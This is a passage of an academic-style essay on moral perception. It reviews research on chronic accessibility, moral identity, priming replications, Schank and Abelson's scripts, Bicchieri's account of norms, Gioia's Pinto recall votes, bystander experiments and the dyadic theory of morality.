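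At points in each story, a string of letters appeared and the student had to decide whether it was an English word. After Leroy's refusal, the word was "disloyal". People recognise words faster when they are already thinking about something related, so a quick response suggests that the student had begun to judge him. Each student's usual time for words that recalled earlier parts of the stories served as a baseline. When a character had refused to help, chronics took 168 milliseconds longer than their baseline to recognise the moral words, and non-chronics took 428 milliseconds longer. When the character had helped, the two groups did not differ reliably.

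Narvaez and colleagues suggest that the non-chronics noticed the moral side of helping but often missed the moral side of not helping. An omission is harder to notice because nothing happens, and John's failure on the train is an omission too. But the researchers concede that they can't tell whether the chronics expected the characters to help and reacted to the refusal, or whether they apply moral concepts to more kinds of behaviour.

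The timing of the listing task is a more serious problem. Higgins, King and Mavin waited a week between the listing task and the test, but Narvaez and colleagues gave both in the same session. Writing words like "loyal" or "selfish" had just prompted students to think about those traits, so the studies can't cleanly separate a lasting habit from a temporary effect. The problem is worse in the second study, where the listing task was scored for much the same words that were later used to measure reaction times. The first study also found a surprisingly large difference between the groups. When students only had to memorise, it was about one and a half standard deviations on the trait cues, which is rare for a personality measure. Repeating the work with a larger sample and a gap of some weeks between the listing task and the test would be more useful than another study of the same design.

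Chronic accessibility may explain how readily someone thinks in moral terms, but it doesn't show that she applies them justly, so it may not amount to virtue. In the second study, the opposites of moral traits also counted as moral terms, so a student could qualify by describing everyone he disliked as selfish or disloyal. Murdoch's M had many judgements about her daughter-in-law before she looked at her again. Similar experiments have found the same kind of effect in aggressive people. In 1995, Arnaldo Zelli and colleagues had participants memorise ambiguous sentences, and hostile trait words helped the aggressive participants recall them more than neutral cues did.

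### Identity, attentiveness and sensitivity to injustice

Other researchers measure lasting differences more directly, by asking people about themselves. Karl Aquino and Americus Reed's *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002) introduced the most widely used scale of moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Respondents imagine a person with nine traits, including caring, fair, honest and kind. They rate how much being such a person matters to them (internalisation) and how far their clothes and visible activities, such as hobbies, express these traits (symbolisation). Both scores correlated with self-reported volunteering, and internalisation also predicted whether high-school students actually gave to a food drive.

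Lapsley and Narvaez suggest that the moral categories most important to a person's identity also come to mind most easily. This is plausible, but the scale doesn't test it, because someone can care deeply about being kind and still be slow to see who needs kindness. The scale also doesn't predict behaviour very strongly. In 2016, Hertz and Krettenauer combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. That corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour between people, and it doesn't show how much of the link depends on what people notice.

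Scott Reynolds's *Moral Attentiveness* (2008) bears more directly on the difference between John and Joan. Reynolds measured perceptual moral attentiveness by asking people how often they encounter ethical issues in daily life, and reflective moral attentiveness by asking how often they think about such issues. In five studies with students and managers, attentiveness was related to how much morally relevant behaviour people recalled and reported, to their awareness of moral issues, and to their own behaviour.

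John would struggle to answer such a questionnaire accurately because he doesn't know about the distress he has missed. He can honestly report that he rarely meets an ethical problem. Someone who sees moral problems where there are none will get a high score. People may also exaggerate their attentiveness because it sounds admirable. Reynolds's findings about recall and awareness partly address these problems, but the best check would be to count what people notice when they don't know the study is about morality.

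Justice sensitivity is how readily people perceive injustice and how strongly they react to it. In *Justice Sensitivity and the Processing of Justice-Related Information* (2011), Anna Baumert and colleagues combined a questionnaire with tests of attention and memory. More justice-sensitive people tended to give more attention to material about injustice and to remember it better. These results don't depend on people's own estimates of what they notice, and a chronically accessible schema for injustice would produce this kind of pattern.

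It also matters whether people are sensitive to injustice as victims, witnesses, beneficiaries or perpetrators, which the questionnaire measures separately. People who are especially sensitive as victims tend to be distrustful and less cooperative, while those who are sensitive in the other three roles tend to help others. The boys in Rice's example, who thought an equal share of the teacher's time was unfair, might have scored highly as victims. The passenger in Blum's taxi example needs to notice an injustice that benefits him.

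### What experience and teaching change

If accessibility comes from frequent use, practice should change what people notice. Narvaez and Bock use research on expertise to describe this change. A beginner knows little more than the name of a type of problem. Someone with intermediate knowledge can pick out its features but needs a lot of information, and comes up with several solutions without being able to choose between them. An expert knows more and has more connections between the things she knows, so a few features can activate the right schema, and she then looks for evidence to confirm it. This is efficient, but looking for confirmation can also entrench a bad first impression.

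In *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, Narvaez and Lapsley contrast this with the common image of a moral agent who calculates before every decision. In the teaching Narvaez recommends, students first see many examples, then learn to attend to particular features and practise particular skills, and only later combine them in complicated cases. Someone like John would see many people in difficulty, in different surroundings, and find out each time what he had missed.

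Some of the best evidence that teaching can help people notice ethical issues comes from dental schools. Muriel Bebeau, with James Rest and others, developed a test in which students listen to recorded conversations between dentists and patients and respond as if they were the dentist. Students have to find the ethical issue for themselves, as Joan had to, and raters score how much of it they recognise. David Baab and Bebeau reported in 1990 that instruction improved students' scores. However, the students know they are in an ethics course and may be listening for an ethical issue.

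Professional training can also have the opposite effect. In a study published in 1992, Philip Hébert and colleagues asked medical students at the University of Toronto to list the ethical issues in four short cases. Second-year students listed more issues than first-year students, but the numbers then fell, and final-year students listed fewer than first-year students. Since the researchers compared different students at a single time, the classes may have differed from the start. But the result is what one would expect if hospital work gave students constant practice with clinical schemas and little with moral ones. Older students may also have left out issues they thought too obvious or too minor to list.

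John Sparks and Shelby Hunt found a similar pattern among market researchers in 1998. They hid ethical issues among other problems in a description of a research project. Practising researchers noticed more of the ethical issues than students did, and researchers who were more thoroughly socialised into their organisations noticed more than those who were less so. But formal training in ethics was associated with slightly lower sensitivity. This is only a correlation, and people who take ethics courses may differ from others in many ways. Still, the findings fit the idea that noticing an issue in a real project depends more on familiarity with such projects than on knowing ethical theory.

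In 2017, Logan Watts and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences and found that it generally worked and had improved over time. But their average combines several outcomes, including knowledge and decision-making, so it can't show how much better students became at noticing moral problems unprompted. A course could greatly improve how students analyse cases without helping them notice such problems.

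### The replication record of social priming

The Donald experiment and the tests of the synapse model rely on priming, in which a researcher exposes people to a word or idea and then measures its effect on something else. *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology* (2014) points out that psychologists have used the term in several ways. In general, priming means that an event makes a later, associated response easier. Social psychologists use the term more specifically for the effects of activating stored knowledge, such as knowledge about traits. Some priming effects are much better established than others. People reliably recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", but it is much less certain that a few words can change how they judge a stranger.

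In 1979, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had participants unscramble sentences that were mostly hostile for one group and mostly neutral for another. Everyone then read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. The first group rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2018, Randy McCarthy and colleagues coordinated 26 replications. In their main analysis, which covered 22 laboratories and 5,610 participants, the difference was 0.08 points. A 2021 project with 29 laboratories also found no reliable effect, and McCarthy and colleagues advised researchers to stop looking for it with methods of this kind.

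In 2024, Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications of social priming studies and found that only 17 per cent produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an author of the original study succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. However, a 2023 meta-analysis of 351 studies by Wenhao Dai and colleagues found a moderate effect of priming on behaviour, which remained after they corrected for publication bias. Such corrections can't fully account for researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best one, so the independent replications, whose methods were fixed in advance, deserve more weight.

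These failures seriously weaken the case for the synapse model. The model's central prediction is about how the effects of brief prompts change over time, and it is now unclear whether such prompts reliably affect impressions at all. The crossover between recent and frequent prompts may be real, but a large study should replicate it before anyone uses it to explain what people notice on trains.

The doubts about priming apply less to lasting differences between people, which don't depend on briefly seeing a few words. Years of practice could make a schema accessible even if unscrambling sentences for ten minutes does nothing. The word-recognition task in the second study by Narvaez and colleagues is also closer to the well-established kind of priming. However, the evidence for chronic accessibility comes largely from the same period and research tradition, often with small samples, so we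 can't assume that all of it would replicate.

Eitam and Higgins suggest a possible explanation for the failures. If a prompt affects only people to whom it matters, researchers who ignore motivation may find no average effect. This could be right, but it could be used to explain away almost any failure unless researchers measure beforehand what matters to each participant and predict who will respond.

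### Does "schema" explain noticing?

The claim that Joan has an accessible schema for distress explains little if the only evidence is that she noticed, and the same is true of the claim that she is sensitive to distress. The theory also allows schemas to direct attention in different ways. Young describes cases in which they direct people towards things that confirm their expectations, while Narvaez and Bock say that they direct attention to the unusual. Both can happen, but the theory needs to specify when each will. Otherwise it could explain equally well why Joan noticed the woman (she expected to see people in need) and why she might not have (the woman looked like any other commuter).

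The account is stronger when researchers measure the schema separately and in advance, as Higgins, King and Mavin did with their one-week gap. It can also predict particular mistakes. If people use a schema to fill gaps, they should not just remember less but also wrongly remember details that belong to the schema, like the missing books. Joan might recall that every seat was taken when one was free. Saying only that Joan is more observant or more caring than John doesn't predict that error.

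No study has yet measured people's moral schemas some weeks beforehand, then placed them in a realistic scene where nobody mentions morality and recorded where they look, what they report and what they wrongly remember. Such a study would also need to measure general alertness, vocabulary and concern for others, any of which might explain the difference between Joan and John just as well as schemas. For now, the experiments by Narvaez and colleagues support only the narrower claim that some people more readily think in moral terms about what they read.

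## How scripts bring norms to mind and let wrongs go unnoticed

The passenger in Blum's taxi example could notice that his driver had passed over someone else only if he had a script for how people normally get taxis, not just a schema for distress. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed the idea of scripts at Yale in the 1970s, while trying to get computers to understand stories. They gave their fullest account in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977).

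### What a script contains

Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced scripts to represent the everyday knowledge that readers use to fill the gaps in stories. Their standard example is a meal in a restaurant. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, give a version adapted from the 1977 book:

| Part of the script | In a restaurant |
|---|---|
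| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scenes | Entering, ordering, eating, leaving |
| Results | The customer is no longer hungry and has less money; the owner has more |

Each scene has default steps, which a reader assumes happened unless told otherwise. When ordering, for example, the customer looks at the menu, chooses a dish and tells the waitress. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank describes a script as a causal chain, in which each step makes the next one possible. The chain can branch (for example, a customer may pay either the waitress or a cashier), but the branches meet again at the events that define the situation, which in a restaurant are eating and paying.

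Schank's group built the restaurant script into a program called SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* describes how it handled a story in which John orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions him eating or paying, but SAM answered "Lobster" when a user asked what John ate, and "John" when asked who paid the bill. The program had matched each sentence to a step in the script, put John in the role of customer, and added the missing steps.

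All this depends on choosing the right script. Schank gave each script "headers", the words and circumstances that call it up. The word "restaurant" should call up the restaurant script only when someone wants a meal, so a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant shouldn't bring menus and tips to mind. FRUMP, a later Yale program that skimmed news stories, became known for misreading a headline about the Pope's death shaking the Western Hemisphere as news of an earthquake. When a program chooses the wrong script, the details it fills in will be wrong too.

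Scripts are closely related to the "frames" that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed at about the same time, and Schank called scripts his group's version of them. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) defines a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party or a certain kind of living room. Its slots have default contents, which better information can easily replace. Unlike a script, which describes a sequence of events, a frame can describe a static scene. Minsky, who acknowledged a debt to Bartlett, also suggested that people look for another frame when one doesn't fit, but that their current goals help determine which mismatches matter. A person could therefore keep a badly fitting frame for a long time if the mismatch didn't affect what they were trying to do.

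Bower and colleagues found that people share scripts and use them to fill gaps in what they remember. When 33 Stanford students listed what people do in a restaurant, only four of the 730 actions they listed were mentioned by just one student. In another experiment, 18 students read short stories about routine activities and recalled them later in the session. About 19 per cent of the actions they recalled were typical of the activity but absent from the story. The figure rose to around 30 per cent when they had also read other stories based on the same script.

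Scripts may make some wrongs easier to notice than others. A wrong is often a departure from the usual routine, and in their last experiment, Bower and colleagues found that people remembered departures that affected a character's goal better than they remembered routine actions. Lehnert observes that every script has a point of view, and the restaurant script takes the customer's. A waiter who never brings the food blocks the customer's goal. But a customer can still finish his meal after humiliating the waiter, or while the cook works unpaid overtime. If the experiment's findings extend to moral events, which it didn't test, these wrongs should be easier to overlook.

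### From a cue to a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses scripts to explain how people come to follow social norms. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she argues that people follow a social norm because they expect most others in their position to follow it (an empirical expectation) and expect most people to think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). They may stop if they lose either expectation. *Shrieking Sirens* (Bicchieri and McNally 2018) contrasts social norms with moral norms, which people typically want to follow whatever others do.

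To have these expectations, a person must first recognise what kind of situation she is in. On Bicchieri's account, this happens in four steps, usually without deliberation:

1. She picks up a cue. At a taxi stop, she sees several people standing in a line with luggage.
2. She puts the situation in a category, which here is a queue.
3. The category calls up a script, in which the person at the front takes the next cab and everyone else moves up.
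4. The script brings expectations with it. She expects the others to wait their turn and to disapprove if she doesn't.

She then has a reason to join the back of the line. If she takes the people for a tour group waiting for a coach, she may walk past them and get into the next cab. The norm about queuing never came to mind, though she hasn't rejected it and may feel strongly about it.

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from economic games. Jean Ensminger ran one among Orma herders in Kenya in which players could keep money or contribute it to a common good. The players soon matched this unfamiliar situation to a familiar category, calling it the "harambee game" after the collections that villages hold for projects such as schools. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published an experiment in 2004 in which American students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where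 each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round when the researchers called it the "Community Game", compared with about a third when they called it the "Wall Street Game".

The name could have changed what players valued or what they expected from each other. In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect, but it disappeared when the players moved one after the other, so that the second player already knew what the first had done. This favours the explanation based on expectations, as Bicchieri's account predicts. It also makes the experiment poor evidence about moral perception, because a player who defects in the Wall Street Game may see that defecting hurts her partner, and defect because she expects him to do the same.

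Shared expectations don't make a norm good, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. People who privately dislike a norm may all follow it because each expects the others to approve of it.

### One sale, two scripts

Suppose Joan's younger colleague Ben asks her over lunch how to find a cheap car. She offers to sell him her old one at the price in an online guide. The car's gearbox slips on cold mornings, but Ben test-drives it on a warm afternoon, likes it and doesn't ask about the gearbox. Joan could understand the situation through either of two scripts.

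| | Private sale | Helping a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | A guide price, a test drive, a form to sign | A request for advice over lunch |
| Roles | Seller and buyer | Adviser and someone who relies on her |
| Default steps | The buyer inspects, asks questions and haggles | The adviser shares what she knows |
| What Joan expects others to do | Sellers answer questions but don't list every fault | People warn their friends about bad purchases |
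| What she expects others to approve of | Getting a fair price without lying | Putting Ben's interests first |
| How her silence looks | Normal | Like a betrayal |

The moral feature is the same however Joan sees the situation, because Ben is about to spend his savings without knowing something important that she knows. If she has the sale script in mind, his failure to ask seems ordinary for a buyer and doesn't stand out, but if she thinks of herself as helping him, she notices his ignorance more than anything else.

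We can't tell from the scripts alone which view is correct. The sale script might be fair between two car dealers. But Ben came to Joan for advice, and she has a reason to prefer the script that earns her more money. If she has both scripts in mind and feels torn, she has noticed the problem and has to decide what to do about it.

### The Pinto recall votes

Like the passengers who stay in their seats, someone who does nothing about a wrong may have missed it, misread it, or understood it and still not acted. Joan would be misreading Ben's silence if she took it for a buyer's informed choice. A script could contribute to any of these three failures.

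*Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 1992) questions the common assumption that people in organisations recognise a moral dilemma when they face one. Gioia's main example is himself. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and criticised the conduct of big business before he joined Ford in 1972, hoping to change it from within. A year later he was coordinating the company's recalls. He later voted twice against recommending a recall of the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind.

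Gioia was overseeing about 100 recall campaigns and watching for new faults. He treated a case as a problem only if it involved many failures or a cause he could trace. These requirements worked much like a script's entry conditions, and the Pinto didn't meet them, because there were few reports and nobody had identified a faulty part. One report included photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it without marking it as special.

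Later he saw a burned Pinto at a Ford depot, felt immediate revulsion, and soon put the case forward for review. Everyone at the review voted against a recall, including him. Then his office learned about crash tests Ford had done before production. The fuel tank had ruptured in eight of 11 cars, and the other three had modifications to protect it. But when the office compared the Pinto with rival small cars, the Pinto seemed only somewhat worse, and Gioia again voted with those who opposed a recall.

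Gioia clearly noticed that people were dying. He explains his votes by arguing that a job's scripts guide what people notice and do, and that these scripts usually leave out moral considerations. If he is right, he read the deaths as a weak case for a recall rather than as a moral emergency, which would explain how someone with his convictions could vote as he did.

Some details in his own account suggest that he understood more than this. Early in the job, he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left someone at risk. He also knew he could have recommended most of the cars on his list on moral grounds, but that colleagues might then have called him a "bleeding heart". Someone who worries about that label has already noticed a moral reason to act. He may have wrongly judged that the reason wasn't strong enough, or he may have found it hard to disagree with everyone else in the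 room.

His memory can't settle the matter. He published the article 17 years after leaving Ford. By then he had taught the case to his own students and, after defending his votes for several years, decided that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. He may have had moral doubts at the review and forgotten them. Script theory itself predicts this kind of error, because people fill gaps in memory with what usually happens. The script explanation is also more flattering to him than cowardice would be.

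Gioia's account of Ford's reasoning also shows how later reporting can affect a participant's story. He repeats the well-known claim that Ford rejected an $11 modification to the tank after estimating that it would cost $137 million and bring benefits of $49.5 million, valuing each of 180 deaths at $200,000. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the memo with these figures concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, and that Ford had prepared it for the federal regulator. Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued in 1999 that there was no single decision at Ford to trade lives for money, and that the car resulted from routines that seemed normal in the industry. This fits Gioia's explanation quite well, but notes from the review meetings, or separate interviews with the others who voted, would be much better evidence of what he noticed.

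### Business decisions and ethical fading

Ford's legal office banned the word "problem" even in service bulletins and told staff to write "condition" instead. A field representative at the company described burning Pintos as "lighting up". Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick argued in 2004 that euphemisms like these contribute to "ethical fading", in which people lose sight of the moral aspects of a decision and see it as purely practical. They think small steps have a similar effect, since each seems acceptable if the last one did. In their view, fading involves self-deception, because people benefit from not seeing what they are doing.

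In their best-known experiments, published in 1999, participants imagined managing a factory that emitted toxic gas. The industry had agreed to run equipment that cleaned the emissions, but each company could save money by breaking the agreement. Some participants learned that there would be inspections, with a small chance of a small fine. They were less likely to keep the agreement than participants who faced no penalty, and more likely to call the choice a business decision rather than an ethical one. A stronger penalty increased cooperation mainly among people who saw the choice as a business decision.

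In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported something similar from ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of them introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents may have stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition on the teachers and started thinking of it as a service they could buy. But parents could also infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late, which could explain the result without any change in what they noticed.

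Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants can't have missed the toxic gas, because the instructions mentioned it. The researchers had already picked out the morally relevant fact, as in the studies that DesAutels criticises. At most, the participants noticed the harm but classified the decision in a way that gave it less weight. They may also have taken weak inspections as a sign that other companies would cheat. And someone who has decided to pollute has a motive to call the decision a business one, so the label could result from the choice rather than cause it.

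To rule this out, researchers need to change the frame themselves. Maryam Kouchaki and colleagues tried this in 2013 by showing people words or pictures related to money. They reported that people then thought in business terms and were more willing to act unethically. But several of their experiments used scrambled sentences, the same kind of prompt that failed in the large replication of Srull and Wyer's study. Other researchers have also struggled to replicate the effects of reminding people about money. Ethical fading remains a plausible description of cases like Gioia's, but these experiments don't show that a business frame stops people from noticing harm.

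### The smoke-filled room

Lehnert listed problems that SAM couldn't solve, including how to tell which unexpected events are strange. Smoke coming out of a wall is strange, but smoke from a barbecue pit in a steak house isn't. Bibb Latané and John Darley had already given people a version of this problem in a study published in 1968. Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke began to come through a wall vent. The researchers waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

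Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke. When students waited in threes, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as one waiting alone, someone would have done so in about 98 per cent of groups. In another condition, each student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one of these ten students reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their faces, but kept working.

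Students did notice the smoke later when they had company. Within five seconds, 63 per cent of those who were alone had seen it, compared with 26 per cent of those with others. Latané and Darley thought this was because people avoid looking around in front of strangers, which is part of how people behave in a waiting room. But a delay of some seconds can't explain six minutes of inaction, and students who were waving smoke out of their faces had noticed it.

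Most of those who stayed put seem to have misread what they saw. Afterwards, they said they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley proposed that each person looked to the others to find out whether something was wrong, saw them looking calm, and concluded that nothing was. In Bicchieri's terms, the others' behaviour was a cue that this was still an ordinary wait.

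The students might also have suspected a fire but been too embarrassed to make a fuss, then thought of steam when asked to explain themselves. In a 1973 study by Abraham Ross and Jannine Braband, some participants waited with an apparently blind person, whose calm was no evidence that the smoke was harmless, since he couldn't see it. He held them back much less than a sighted companion did. Embarrassment alone wouldn't predict this, unless people feel less embarrassed when the other person can't see them.

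A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,700 participants, found that each person is less likely to help when bystanders are present, although the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. Victims in a crowd may still usually get help. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues reported on security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present. A fight is much easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent. The smoke experiment is also an unusual test of morality, since the students who ignored the smoke were risking their own lives too.

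### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Daniel Batson tested 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary in a study published in 1973. Each student prepared a short talk and walked to another building to record it. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road and a Samaritan stops to help him. The others were to talk about the jobs that seminary graduates do. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, coughing and groaning.

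The researchers told some students before they left that they were already late, others that the assistant was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. Only one of the ten who were told they were late offered some kind of help, compared with ten of the 22 who were told the assistant was ready and five of the eight who were told they had time to spare. Among students who were going to talk about the parable, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of those who were going to talk about jobs.

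Darley and Batson didn't treat the second difference as real because it wasn't statistically significant. In 1975, Anthony Greenwald argued that their data favored an effect of the parable over no effect. With only 40 students, the study can't show whether having a story about helping in mind makes people more likely to help. The effect of hurry is larger, but it also depends heavily on what ten late students did.

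Unusually for an experiment on helping, the scoring distinguished students who didn't seem to notice that the man might need help from those who noticed but offered none. The published results are averages over the whole scale, so we can't tell from them how many students were in each group. Darley and Batson thought there were some in both. They concluded from what some students said afterwards that hurry had kept these students from seeing that they had a moral decision to make about the man. Others arrived looking anxious and upset, which suggests that they had understood he might need help and decided not to stop.

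Those who decided not to stop may have had a moral reason, since the researcher was relying on them to arrive on time. Batson and colleagues tested this in 1978 by varying how much the participant's arrival mattered to the research. Hurry reduced helping mainly when people believed their arrival mattered a great deal. This suggests that at least some people faced a conflict between two obligations. It doesn't rule out a failure to notice, because people may also concentrate harder on an errand they think is important. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people as soon as they arrived to describe everything they had passed, before anyone mentioned the man or asked why they hadn't stopped.

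## How people recognise an agent, a victim and a harm in an event

The man slumped in the doorway at Princeton could have been ill, drunk or the victim of an assault. The students who passed him saw only the result. To recognise an assault, they would have had to infer that someone had acted on him and had meant to hurt him. Psychologists call the person who acts the "agent" and the person affected by the action the "patient". Observers can often identify both almost immediately, but working out what the agent intended may require facts that no image shows.

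### Who did what to whom

In 2013, Alon Hafri, Anna Papafragou and John Trueswell published experiments in which people saw photographs of events, such as a girl pushing a boy, for either 37 or 73 milliseconds. Both times are shorter than a blink, which takes at least 100 milliseconds. Participants then answered questions such as whether the boy was performing the action. *Thematic roles*, a review of research on agents and patients (those acted on), notes that participants did better than chance even at 37 milliseconds.

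Posture is an important clue, because agents tend to lean in with their arms or legs stretched out. But a woman reaching out to catch a falling man looks a lot like a woman pushing him over. Someone who glimpsed her could correctly identify her as the agent without knowing whether she was catching him or pushing him. People can also do better than chance and still make many mistakes. In 2007, Christian Dobel and colleagues showed people line drawings of more complex scenes, and participants identified the action in only 19 per cent of trials after 100 milliseconds and 46 per cent after 300.

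Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland (2016), in *Extraction of Event Roles From Visual Scenes*, tested whether people register who is acting and who is being acted on even when their task doesn't require it. Each of 24 participants saw about 1,600 photographs of a man and a woman interacting, and pressed a button to show which side one of them was on. They took 383 milliseconds on average, and about 6 milliseconds longer if the person they were looking for had changed role since the last photograph, for example from feeding the other person to being kicked by them.

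Participants in this experiment also occasionally answered questions about which action they had just seen, and these questions may have made them think about the events. A second experiment with 24 new participants left the questions out and still found a delay of about 3 milliseconds. These differences are tiny, but each participant gave more than a thousand usable responses, and most participants showed the effect (21 in the first experiment and 17 in the second).

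If people look at agents first, a victim might stand out less than the person hurting him, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Hafri and colleagues found no consistent advantage for agents. The eye-tracking study *Humans and great apes visually track event roles in similar ways* found that adult humans and apes looked mainly at the agent at the start of an action on food. When the patient (the one acted on) was another animate being, this bias disappeared and they looked back and forth between the two. In *To act or be acted upon*, Knowlton, Schwitzgebel and Hafri (2026) say it is still unclear whether vision and language give the two roles similar priority.

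Moral perception requires more than identifying the agent and the patient in an event. Kicking and feeding both have these roles, so an observer must also recognise which of the two is a harm.

### Seeing causes and reading intentions

When one disc touches another and the second immediately moves off, people have a strong impression that the first pushed it. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, who studied such displays in the 1940s, thought people see the push rather than infer it. According to *Causal Perception(s)* (Kominsky and Wenig, 2025), the best evidence for this comes from adaptation. After people have watched many of these "launches", they are less likely to see a launch in an ambiguous display, but only if the display falls on the same part of the retina as the earlier launches. A change in how people reason about collisions wouldn't depend on where the image falls. Ohl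 and Rolfs, in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, found that the process is also sensitive to the objects' direction of motion.

Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez showed in 2018 that impressions like these can affect moral judgements. Participants watched simple animations of a car collision that left a person injured. It was unclear whether one car had knocked the other forward, but irrelevant movements added nearby strengthened the impression that it had. Participants' moral judgements shifted accordingly, apparently without their knowing why. Changing the timing of the added movements by fractions of a second also changed the judgements, and disrupting the perception of motion removed the effect.

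This is good evidence that a causal illusion can influence what people think of a driver. It doesn't show that people see wrongness, because they may see a cause and then judge whoever seems responsible. *Moral Kinematics* (Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin, 2012) makes the broader claim that physical features of an event affect moral judgement by affecting perceived causality, but this doesn't show that people see wrongness either.

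People readily attribute intentions to almost anything that moves in the right way. In a 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of moving triangles and a circle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually as people. Small changes in a film can also mislead viewers about what someone intended. In 2016, Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse reported that people who watched a video of a real shooting in slow motion thought the shooting was more deliberate than those who watched it at normal speed did. Slowing the video made it seem that the gunman had more time to think.

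Sometimes a person's movements don't reveal their intention at all. A New York taxi driver turned away Cynthia Jordan as if he were going off duty, then stopped for two white women. Until he stopped for them, his behaviour looked the same as it would have if he had really been going off duty.

### The moral dyad

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, propose that people recognise wrongs with a single template, the moral dyad, which pairs an intentional agent with a suffering patient. They compare it to people's mental image of a dog as an animal that barks and has a tail, even though some dogs don't bark and others have no tail. Similarly, an act can be wrong without fitting the dyad well, but on this view people understand it by comparing it with acts that do, such as one person deliberately hurting another.

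The theory rests on research into mind perception, or how people decide what kind of mind something has. In a large survey published in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of adults, babies, animals, God and others. The answers varied along two dimensions: experience (the capacity to feel, for instance, pain, hunger or pleasure) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). People thought adults had plenty of both, babies and animals had experience but little agency, and God had agency but little experience. The more experience they saw in something, the more they thought it deserved rights, and the more agency they saw in it, the more they held it responsible for its actions.

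Interfering with how people think about minds can also change their moral judgements. In a 2010 study, Young and others used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in thinking about other people's mental states. Participants then gave less weight to what agents had intended and more to the outcome. This confirms the widely accepted view that intention matters to moral judgement, but it doesn't show that every wrong seems to have a victim.

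Gray and Wegner found in 2009 that people tend to see someone as either a moral agent, who does good or harm, or a victim, even though one person can be both. This tendency is called moral typecasting. Participants judged that both heroes and villains would feel less pain from an injury than other people, and they would rather let a hero suffer pain than an ordinary person. Another study found that people escape blame more effectively by presenting themselves as victims than as heroes. If typecasting also affects what people notice, they could fail to see that a colleague known for looking after everyone needs help, even when she is visibly exhausted.

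Many studies also find that people blame victims, which seems to contradict the idea that victims receive less blame. Gray and colleagues reply that participants in those studies often felt complicit in the suffering. A later version of the theory adds that people may reverse the roles, for example by seeing a man accused of rape as the real victim. Both explanations may be true, but a theory that allows for both more and less blame needs to predict which will occur.

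If people have such a template, they should fill in a missing half, much as a restaurant script leads readers to assume that someone paid the bill. For example, a wrong without an obvious victim should make people think of suffering. Gray and Adrian Ward had participants read about someone burning a flag, then rate either how painful a cut finger and a stubbed toe would be or how disgusting two foods were. Those who thought the flag burning more immoral rated the injuries as more painful, but not the foods as more disgusting.

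Conversely, suffering should make people look for someone to blame. A medieval French court once tried and hanged a pig found beside a dead child. Gray and Wegner also found that strong belief in God was more common in American states with poorer health, but this is much weaker evidence because those states also differ in wealth, education and history.

The dyad is mainly a theory of how people recognise wrongs, but much of what a morally perceptive person notices is need. It does little to explain how someone notices the woman with the heavy bags, who is in distress although nobody is harming her. It might even lead Joan to look for a culprit among the seated passengers.

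### The 2018 version

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, accept several commentators' complaint that the earlier claims went beyond the evidence. They propose that people condemn an act more strongly the more it violates a norm, provokes negative feeling and seems harmful. They use "harm" to mean that an intentional agent appears to cause damage to a vulnerable patient, so a rockfall that injures a walker doesn't count. Harm is also a matter of degree and depends on what the observer perceives. For example, the Brahman Indians whom the anthropologist Richard Shweder studied thought it very wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral, because they believed this condemned the father's soul to suffer.

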